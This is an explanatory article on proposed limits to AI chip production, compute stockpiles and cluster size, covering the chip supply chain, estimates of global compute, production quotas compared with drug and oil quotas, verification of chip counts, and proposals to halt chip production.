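# Limits on AI chip production, compute stockpiles and the size of AI computing clusters

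## How AI computing capacity is made, held and connected

Limits on AI hardware are rules, some in force but most only proposed, that restrict the physical equipment companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. This equipment is chiefly AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors for the matrix arithmetic (multiplying and adding large grids of numbers) that makes up most of the work of a modern AI model. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators might want to restrict hardware. Chips are tangible, so an authority can find large collections of them, count them and keep them from particular users, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Very few firms can make the chips, which also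 makes them easier to regulate.

Limits on AI computing capacity come in four kinds. A production cap restricts how many AI chips, or how much total chip performance, manufacturers may make in a given period. A stock limit restricts how many chips a country or company may hold at one time. A cluster limit restricts how many chips, or how much computing speed, one facility may join together, or how quickly data may pass between the chips. A per-run cap restricts the total computation a developer may use to train one model, whatever hardware the developer owns. Per-run caps are the most familiar kind in proposals to restrain frontier AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, though five included some restriction on bandwidth (the rate at which chips exchange data) or latency (the delay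 in that exchange).

### From design to data center

A chip begins as a set of files describing its physical layout. Producing these files takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people. Nvidia is the largest designer. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google came second by volume, mostly with TPUs for its own data centers, followed by Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei supplied roughly 6% of chips in 2025 through a separate manufacturing chain, because US export controls restrict its access to the factories that the others use.

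TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Machines in these plants build up circuits layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which weigh 165 tons each. This process produces the logic die, the part of the chip that calculates.

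Chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM. It has become the most expensive part of the product. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13–14%. In late 2025, HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on the industry. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of a 25-year career.

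TSMC then joins memory and logic through advanced packaging. Its process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts the pieces on a shared base with dense wiring between them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity. The market research firm TrendForce reports that Intel is preparing a competing process, EMIB-T, for high-volume production to serve customers in 2027, and that the Taiwanese packaging company ASE offers another. Neither company packages AI chips at TSMC's scale yet.

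Some of these inputs limit AI chip production much more than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phone and computer chips take much of the remaining logic. An AI chip designer short of logic wafers could therefore outbid a phone company for them, while one short of HBM or packaging had to wait for suppliers to build new capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* predicts that logic supply will tighten too as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to a more advanced TSMC process. People who write about hardware limits call a production step a chokepoint when so few firms control it that restricting those firms restricts the entire chain. ASML and TSMC are each chokepoints on their own, and the three memory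 makers together form another.

Finished chips go to server assemblers, including Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan and Dell in the United States, which combine them with ordinary processors, power supplies and networking equipment. The assembled racks then go to a data center. This stage matters more for counting chips than for controlling them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chip vendors generally record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be the assembler. It can then take weeks or months before the chips are used.

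### Units of computing

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one task. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. If it sustains 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size would take about 290 days.

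Since chips differ in speed, researchers usually convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory, networking and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed. It can mislead when applied to running finished models. The world's capacity for AI agents' workloads grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

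US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100's TPP is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so TPP is about the same whichever precision the manufacturer quotes.

Electrical power is the easiest measure to observe from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts (MW) with roughly 10,000 H100s, or 1,000 watts per chip, though the chip alone is rated at 700 watts. A facility also needs power for cooling, networking and power distribution. Epoch takes a facility's total draw as about twice the power of its chips in one dataset and 2.5 times in another, which would put the same 10,000 chips at 14 to 17.5 MW. A limit written in megawatts therefore has to specify what it covers, such as the chips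 alone or the whole facility.

AI chips also differ greatly in how much computing they deliver per unit of power. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW of power for its computing equipment. Epoch puts that at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee owned by SpaceX, which implies that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW. Colossus 2 therefore gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

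### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold computing capacity equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that capacity equal to about 16 million H100s was operating by then, assuming that chips take three months to install. Both figures are modelled from company accounts and analysts' reports, and most of the underlying sales estimates have 90% intervals with an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

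Koopmanschap and Barten, using the same data, give a total of 20.2 million "chips". They trace 15.7 million to an owning company, attribute 1.12 million to China and leave 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, because China's portion is just over 5% of the total, the same share that Epoch gives for China's computing power. The number of physical chips shipped also happens to be roughly 20 million, because older, slower models offset faster ones.

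Ownership of AI computing capacity is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the US "hyperscalers" that run the largest fleets of data centers, held 71% of the world's capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those were in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 5% share attributed to Chinese companies omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (median estimate, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch AI's newer figures, from October 2026, sort chips by where they ended up instead of by who bought them. They show that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China,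 including chips that China makes itself.

The companies that train the leading models are often not the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity from cloud providers, and Google's and Meta's AI laboratories share their parent companies' machines with other divisions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each of the five leading developers used in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined:

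| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of what was operating. Much of the rest is used to rank posts and advertisements, add AI features to search engines, or serve the cloud companies' many other customers. A rule on how much computing a company may "hold" would affect OpenAI very differently depending on whether it counted owned or rented chips.

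Capacity is growing so fast that any of these totals will be out of date within months. The amount the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months; in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was closer to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the capacity that all designers combined had sold by the end of 2025.

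Individual sites have grown even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was under 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest data center by power in November 2026 was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's 824 MW site in Abilene, Texas. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

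AI chips go on working after developers stop training their largest models on them in favor of newer chips, which deliver much more performance per dollar and per watt. For Nvidia designs since the V100, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. How long chips physically last is disputed, but many that Nvidia and others sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning that the last two years of shipments make up most of such a fast-growing stock.

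### Training, inference and the links between chips

Training sets a model's weights, the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Chips run examples through the model, measure the error, compute a small correction to every weight, and repeat this many times. The total arithmetic used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

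No single chip has enough memory to hold a frontier model, or enough speed to train one in a useful time. Developers therefore divide the model among a group of chips, which exchange intermediate results during each calculation. They also run many such groups in parallel, each training its own copy of the model on different data. At the end of every step, the groups have to combine their corrections so that every copy starts the next step with the same weights.

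Pooling the corrections requires fast links. If a model has a trillion weights and each correction is stored in two bytes, each copy has two terabytes to exchange at every step. That takes 160 seconds over a single link carrying 12.5 gigabytes a second, or two seconds over eighty such links in parallel. Engineers can keep the chips calculating while data is in transit, compress the corrections or exchange them less often, but slow links will still leave expensive chips idle much of the time. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between chips or groups of chips, therefore limits how large a cluster is worth building. It is also why developers have tended to put all the chips for one run in one place.

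Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Each copy of the model needs only enough chips to hold it and respond at a reasonable speed. Because the copies don't have to share corrections with each other, as they do in training, an operator can spread thousands of them across many sites. Inference can still depend on connections between machines, though less than training does. When AI agents work through long tasks, their servers keep reusing stored results from earlier steps, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that these results have to move efficiently between machines.

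AI developers use the same chips for inference and for research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A cap on chip production or stockpiles would limit all of these uses, while a cap on the computing used in each training run would limit only training.

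Limits on cluster size are hard to define because a data center and a cluster are not the same thing. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any computing that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. A thousand-megawatt campus may therefore hold one cluster or several, and a cluster may span more than one campus.

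## Annual quotas on AI chip production

A production quota applies before chips reach a data center, so it avoids the problem of deciding where one cluster ends and another begins. The fullest proposal is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which makes quotas one part of a "pause button" for halting AI training above a chosen size. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals in July 2026. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it: this one, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

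Under the plan from Al Ramiah and colleagues, states would first agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip. They could base the definition on computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on MLPerf, a standard set of timed AI tasks. Governments would then divide production quotas among their manufacturers, coordinating through a treaty or an alliance of chip-producing states. The plan's examples are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China, which also makes AI chips.

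Manufacturers would need a license to produce more than a set amount. Those that exceeded their quotas or falsified records could face fines, lose the license or lose access to lithography machines and design software. Factories would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and national regulators, helped by international inspectors, would compare the ledger with actual output and shipping data. Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. The plan gives no figure for the cap and no method for calculating one. Instead it points to existing quota systems, chiefly those for controlled drugs and oil. (It also mentions the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less.)

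### The comparison with drug quotas

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits how much of each tightly controlled drug, such as oxycodone or amphetamine, US manufacturers may make each year, and gives each manufacturer a share of the total. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) explains that the total must cover the country's estimated medical, scientific and industrial needs, plus exports and reserve stocks. The agency estimates these amounts from manufacturers' sales reports, commercial prescription data and forecasts from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For fentanyl and four other opioids, it must also estimate how much is diverted to illegal use.

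Even with all this information, the quotas are contentious. The proposal for 2026 drew 5,044 comments, including many from patients who struggled to fill prescriptions and blamed the quotas. The DEA replied that shortages can have other causes, such as manufacturing problems. There is some support for this from 2022, when makers of amphetamine medicines sold only about 70% of what their quotas allowed, according to the FDA, and left about a billion permitted doses unmade or unshipped. Chip output could likewise fall well below a cap if companies had trouble using their quotas and the regulator could not quickly reassign those quotas to other companies.

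A chip regulator would have no equivalent of prescriptions from which to estimate demand. Demand for computing depends on its price and on what AI models can do, and each year the industry has added about 2.5 times as much capacity as the year before. The DEA tries to meet all legitimate demand while keeping drugs away from illegal users, but a chip quota that met all demand would not slow anything, so the regulator would have to decide how much legitimate use to leave unserved.

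Chips also keep working for years, whereas patients use up drugs. Suppose a quota began when manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total at the end of 2025, and allowed 5 million more each year (an illustrative figure). If no chips wore out, the world's stock would still double in four years.

### The comparison with oil quotas

OPEC, a group of oil-exporting states, and OPEC+, a wider group that includes Russia, set output targets for their members. Enerdata's *OPEC+ keeps November 2026 production targets unchanged amid supply disruptions* (2026) lists targets ranging from 10.5 million barrels a day for Saudi Arabia to 0.8 million for Oman.

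Such targets probably don't restrain anyone. Colgan (2013) ran four tests of whether OPEC holds down its members' output and found no evidence that it does. One test compared 42 oil-producing states over about 30 years. OPEC members extracted their reserves more slowly than other states, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Colgan accounted for factors such as reserves per person and investment risk. Another test showed that members consistently exceed their quotas, but CFR, a US foreign policy institute, points out that this is weak evidence because OPEC may set quotas expecting members to cheat. A more persuasive result is that the quotas did little to predict how members' output changed from month to month.

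The United Arab Emirates' exit from OPEC shows how a quota can drive a member out. The country expanded its oil production capacity by nearly 40% in six years, according to The National (2026), while disputing the quota that kept much of that capacity idle. Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production* (2026) reports that the country pumped about 3 million barrels a day before the Iran war, against a capacity of about 4.8 million. In April 2026 it announced it was leaving OPEC after more than 50 years.

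A chip quota would be easier to police than an oil quota, because dozens of states pump oil, whereas TSMC makes nearly all AI chips and three companies make most of the memory. But a chip quota might be harder to sustain. OPEC members share a financial reason to comply, since limiting output raises the price of each barrel. States in a chip agreement would give up computing capacity for safety, and a government that came to doubt the danger would have a strong reason to leave. Supply from outside the agreement would be a problem for both kinds of quota. Argus Media lists rising output from non-members and "shadow fleets", tankers that carry sanctioned oil, among the things that have weakened coordinated oil limits. The equivalents for chips are Huawei's separate supply chain and chip smuggling.

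### Counting what the factories make

MIRI's draft treaty covers chip counting in more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban AI training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities. Under Article VI, which covers production, an international technical body would track chips from the fabrication of memory and logic through testing, packaging and assembly until they reached a declared facility. Any plant that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

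The article mentions a production cap only in its last paragraph, as an option. The treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production", leaving room to replace aging chips and expand modestly. The cap is meant to stop a state from building up chips and factories, leaving the treaty and then racing to superintelligence. The draft relies on monitoring to prevent forbidden training while the treaty is in force, and a cap could hardly prevent it. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and any quota large enough to keep today's AI services running would leave far more chips than that.

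In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. Arms control offers some methods. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Because chips are far smaller than missiles and their capabilities are hard to judge from the outside, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a system that adds regular stock reports and production-line instruments to gate monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could also examine a sample of chips partway through production.

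The most useful check would be to compare the quantities at each step, since different companies report them. As an illustration, suppose that every chip of a certain design contains two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and that the suppliers report the following numbers for one quarter.

| Step | Reported quantity | Chips this accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Logic fabrication | 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, 80% of them working | 240,000 |
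| Memory | 1,920,000 HBM stacks delivered | 240,000 |
| Packaging | 15,000 packaging wafers with 16 chips each | 240,000 |
| Final testing | Chips that passed | 205,000 |

For example, a packaging company might receive parts for 240,000 chips and produce 205,000. If inspectors found 12,000 failed chips in the scrap store and another 15,000 still on the line, the company would have to explain the remaining 8,000. That is only about 4% of output, but if each of those chips matched an H100, together they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under four days. The regulator would need either a very accurate count or other ways to find a cluster of that size.

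The logic figures are the easiest to falsify because manufacturers keep their yields (the share of dies that work) secret. If the true yield in this example were 85%, the fab would have an extra 30,000 good dies, enough for 15,000 undeclared chips. But finishing those chips would require 120,000 more HBM stacks and space on a packaging line, so a memory maker and a packager would both have to join in the fraud or fail to notice it. A packaging plant's machines also limit how many wafers it can process, which caps chip output.

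Inspectors would still need to know each chip's design. If a company fitted some chips with four stacks of HBM instead of eight, the same delivery of memory would supply more chips. Some inference chips use no HBM and keep their data in memory on the processor, so a count of stacks would miss them. Wafers also spend months in production, so inspectors would have to match one quarter's finished chips with wafers started in an earlier quarter.

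### Counting chips or counting performance

Even a perfect count of chips would not measure how much computing capacity factories had produced. A quota of a million chips a year, for example, would allow 2.3 times as much computing if manufacturers made Google's seventh-generation TPUs instead of H100s. A company with a fixed number of chips to sell would also have a strong incentive to make each one as powerful as possible, for instance by joining more dies in one package and counting it as a single chip. If designers doubled the speed of a chip every two years (an illustrative rate), the capacity added each year under a constant quota would quadruple in four years.

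A quota on total performance removes that incentive. *Article II*, the definitions in a version of the MIRI draft published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of individual chips, giving 253,440 for 16 H100s, or 15,840 each. A yearly quota of 15.84 billion TPP would allow a million H100s, or about 435,000 chips that were 2.3 times as fast. Similarly, US law requires the DEA to set its national totals by quantity of each drug, not by number of tablets, so manufacturers cannot get around a total by making the tablets stronger.

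Chips' performance is harder to verify than their number. Inspectors have to test samples of each design and check that the manufacturer hasn't sold a slowed-down chip that a software update can speed up again. Like H100-equivalents, TPP also doesn't measure memory bandwidth.

Neither kind of quota accounts for better software. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that computing caps alone were unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

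Article VIII of MIRI's draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of fabricating them. That would make a simple count of chips more reliable, but it might also slow improvements in phones, whose processors come from the same advanced factories.

### Limiting the speed of each chip

Regulators could instead limit the speed of individual chips. In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, Burns (2024) argues for limiting how densely manufacturers pack transistors, mainly to save energy, but does not propose a figure. Densely packed transistors produce heat that is hard to remove, and Burns blames the industry's pursuit of density for its growing demand for power and cooling.

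Burns's own figures suggest that a limit on chips might not save energy. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, and Burns attributes such gains largely to rising density. If a limit froze chip designs and efficiency would otherwise have kept improving at that rate, each computation would take four times as much electricity after about four and a half years as without the limit. Energy use would fall only if people also did much less computing.

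A limit on chip speed alone does not cap the total computing power produced, since manufacturers can make more of the slower chips. Adding a limit on the number of chips sets a ceiling equal to that number multiplied by the permitted speed. A speed limit would still make large training runs more expensive, because developers would have to connect more chips and move more data between them.

Article VII of MIRI's draft treaty would use speed limits for a different purpose, to help inspectors tell permitted inference from forbidden training. The treaty's technical body could restrict the operating speed or memory bandwidth of chips in monitored facilities. These limits would apply to existing chips, and the body could change them without redesigning the chips.

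### Other users, prices and profits

A quota's effect on other electronics would depend on where in the supply chain it applied. A quota on logic wafers would mostly affect phone and PC makers, because AI chips use only a small part of the world's advanced logic, while a quota on finished AI chips would hardly affect them. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialized matrix circuits.

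According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a quota covering only chips at least as powerful as an H100 would currently exempt nearly all consumer PCs. The threshold would need updating as consumer chips improve. If their speed doubled every three years, consumer PCs that started at a third of an H100's capacity would reach the threshold in under five years.

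Scientists have less protection, because many supercomputers for weather forecasting and physics use the same accelerators as AI companies. The DEA includes research needs in its drug quotas, and a chip regulator could likewise reserve a share for laboratories. Without a reserved share, universities would have to outbid AI developers for a smaller supply. A quota reduces chip use by buyers who can't pay the higher price, and they may well not be the ones using chips dangerously.

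Manufacturers could even earn more under a quota. Suppose they would have sold 10 million chips at $30,000 each, for $300 billion. If a quota of 8 million pushed the price to $40,000, they would earn $320 billion while making fewer chips. They would earn less if buyers cut back sharply as prices rose, but recent demand suggests that many would pay the higher price. Companies that already owned chips, especially the large US cloud companies, would also gain because they could charge more to rent them out.

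Companies that had just built new memory or packaging plants would do worst, because a quota would leave part of their investment idle. Like the UAE with its unused oil wells, they would have good reason to lobby against the limit. The idle plants would also make the agreement easier to break, because a government that withdrew could restart them at once. The cap in MIRI's draft is meant to prevent that kind of spare capacity from building up.

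## A complete halt to AI chip production

A halt is a production quota of zero. Regulators would not have to estimate demand or divide an allowance among companies, which are the hardest parts of running a quota. They would still have to define an AI chip and inspect factories that continue to make phone and PC processors.

### Origins of the proposal

The idea is older than the current AI industry. In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Gwern asked how a world government might delay whole brain emulation, the detailed computer simulation of a human brain. Emulation would need enormous computing power, so it would depend on Moore's law, the long trend toward more transistors per chip at lower cost. AI written from scratch might need far less hardware if someone found efficient algorithms. Slowing chip progress would therefore make such AI more likely to arrive before emulation, an order many people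 regarded as dangerous.

To Gwern, chip factories, or fabs, looked like the place to intervene. Twenty companies could make chips with older 130-nanometer technology, but only five could make the most advanced chips of 2012. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. Regulation might have pushed production into smaller factories, but Gwern argued that their chips would be so expensive that progress would slow anyway. He did not go as far as recommending the policy, and acknowledged that more expensive processors would hurt poor countries and that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

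*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, mainly defends companies' promises to stop development if their safeguards fall behind their models. Christiano thought a world united around preventing catastrophe could reduce risk further through a lasting global pause on frontier AI, including "a moratorium on the development and production of some types of computing hardware". In the actual world, Christiano expected such a pause to have significant drawbacks and thought governments were unlikely to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger.

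By 2026 some people were proposing a halt as immediate policy. Knaan Harpaz, in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), calls for a full stop to the production and sale of new AI accelerators meant for training clusters in data centers. The argument starts from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They trail the best closed models by between three and 18 months, and researchers have stripped the safety training from one of them, Meta's Llama 3 70B, in under an hour for less than $2.50. Harpaz concludes that even perfect safety work at the leading companies would gain a couple of years at most, and that only a limit on chips would reach everyone.

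Export controls on EUV lithography machines and agreements with fabs would enforce the halt. At first, enforcement would depend mostly on the agreements, because TSMC already owns the machines it uses. The halt could not target only chips meant for training, because the same chips also do inference, so it would have to cover nearly all data center AI chips.

The AI researcher David Krueger wants to go further and "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain", removing existing AI chips as well as the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above market price. Governments might also need to watch people who had worked in the industry, to make sure they weren't rebuilding it in secret. Krueger sees this as a way to avoid much wider surveillance. In his view, if dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments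 may end up monitoring everyone who owns a computer, or bombing data centers in a crisis.

MIRI treats a ban as a fallback. Its draft treaty would let monitored factories keep producing AI chips, but the treaty notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It suggest banning all new ones if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. A ban would keep new chips from being diverted, but it wouldn't help inspectors find the tens of millions that companies have already bought.

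### Hiding a factory and hiding a data center

Knaan Harpaz argues that fabs, unlike data centers, are not easy to hide. A leading-edge fab costs over $20 billion, takes years to build and needs ASML's EUV machines. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the chip supply chain.

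However, MIRI thinks governments could find large data centers too. Satellites can detect the buildings, their heat and their power lines. A state might hide a data center inside a mountain with its own generators, like the US military's Cheyenne Mountain command center. That site could probably power about 10,000 advanced AI chips, which would take roughly one tank truck of diesel a day. Running 200,000 chips would take about 20 trucks a day.

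The main advantage of a fab for inspectors is therefore that it can't be small. One truck a day might escape notice, and 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, but nobody can make advanced chips in a facility that small. Finding a fab isn't enough, however, if it makes both phone processors and AI chips. Inspectors would also need access to the production line, or governments would have to close the plant and give up its other products.

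### The arithmetic of a frozen stock

A simple rule gives the world's stock of chips from one year to the next:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − share of chips lost) + new production

Under a halt, new production is zero. Under a per-run cap, it can be as large as customers will pay for.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it reached 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million were new that year. If sales were 2.5 times as large in 2026, in line with the recent trend, they would add 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million. Epoch more loosely expects the stock to grow to two to three times its size in 2026, which would bring it to 40 to 60 million.

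The share of chips lost each year is harder to estimate. Critics of the industry's accounting put the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites an unnamed Google architect who gave one to two years for heavily used chips, and three at most. Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts that claim and cites evidence that chips last longer. Google has said that some of its TPUs are still running at full load after eight years. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020.

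A halt would remove part of this disagreement. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a cloud company with limited electricity replaces working chips because newer ones earn several times as much per kilowatt. With no newer chips to buy, owners would run the old ones until they broke.

The best public evidence on breakage comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty memory in 54 days, a rate of about 9% of the chips a year. That may be too high, since technicians can repair or restart some faulty chips. It may be too low for later years, because chips probably fail more often as they age and a halt would cut off the supply of replacements.

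The table shows the world's stock of AI chips at the end of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents, if production halts at the end of 2026. The last two rows instead show a per-run cap with no limit on production.

| Scenario | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, 9% of chips fail each year | 53 | 49 | 44 | 40 |
| Halt, every chip lasts exactly three years | 52 | 47 | 33 | 0 |
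| Per-run cap, output stays at its 2026 level, 9% fail | 53 | 82 | 108 | 131 |
| Per-run cap, output grows 2.5-fold a year, 9% fail | 53 | 132 | 328 | 820 |

If 9% of chips fail each year, then after three years a per-run cap would leave between 3 and 20 times as many chips as a halt would. The upper figure is hard to believe because it requires chip output to grow 2.5-fold a year. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to nearly double annually. Epoch AI estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP. If it nearly doubled every year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029.

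The size of the stock would depend heavily on when production stopped. A halt at the end of 2025 would have frozen it at 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 53 million. If factories were allowed to finish the wafers already on their lines, three more months of output on the current trend would add about 14 million, a quarter of the stock.

### What existing chips could still do

Knaan Harpaz acknowledges that existing chips might be enough for dangerous training runs but argues that a halt would at least stop runs from growing. Harpaz thinks the most dangerous capabilities will probably come from runs much larger than today's.

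Even if the stock of chips stopped growing, the largest training run could still grow, because companies could move chips into training from experiments and from serving customers. One million H100-equivalents working at 40% of peak speed can perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, if their owner can network them well enough. OpenAI was using more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer that had been giving 5% of its chips to its largest run could make that run ten times as large by giving it 50%, but service to its customers would get noticeably worse.

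Dismantling the stock, as Krueger proposes, would answer this objection if governments could find nearly all the chips. If they recovered 99% of 53 million H100-equivalents, the missing 530,000, assembled in one cluster, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under a week. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought more than that number into China by the end of 2025. This casts doubt on Knaan Harpaz's claim that smuggling hardly matters because frontier training takes more than 50,000 chips.

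Another weakness, according to Knaan Harpaz, is that models can produce better answers by "thinking longer", which uses more computation each time someone runs them but doesn't require a larger training cluster. If progress came mainly from this, a halt on new chips would do less to restrain it. Existing chips could support a great deal of such thinking, particularly if companies served fewer customers.

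### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up while a limit is in force and that developers could use for training all at once when the limit ends. Christiano warned in 2023 that if Western countries paused large training runs but not chip production, developers could later use the additional hardware to catch up faster. In the table, if a per-run cap lapsed at the end of 2029, developers would have at least 131 million H100-equivalents, compared with 40 million after a halt to chip production.

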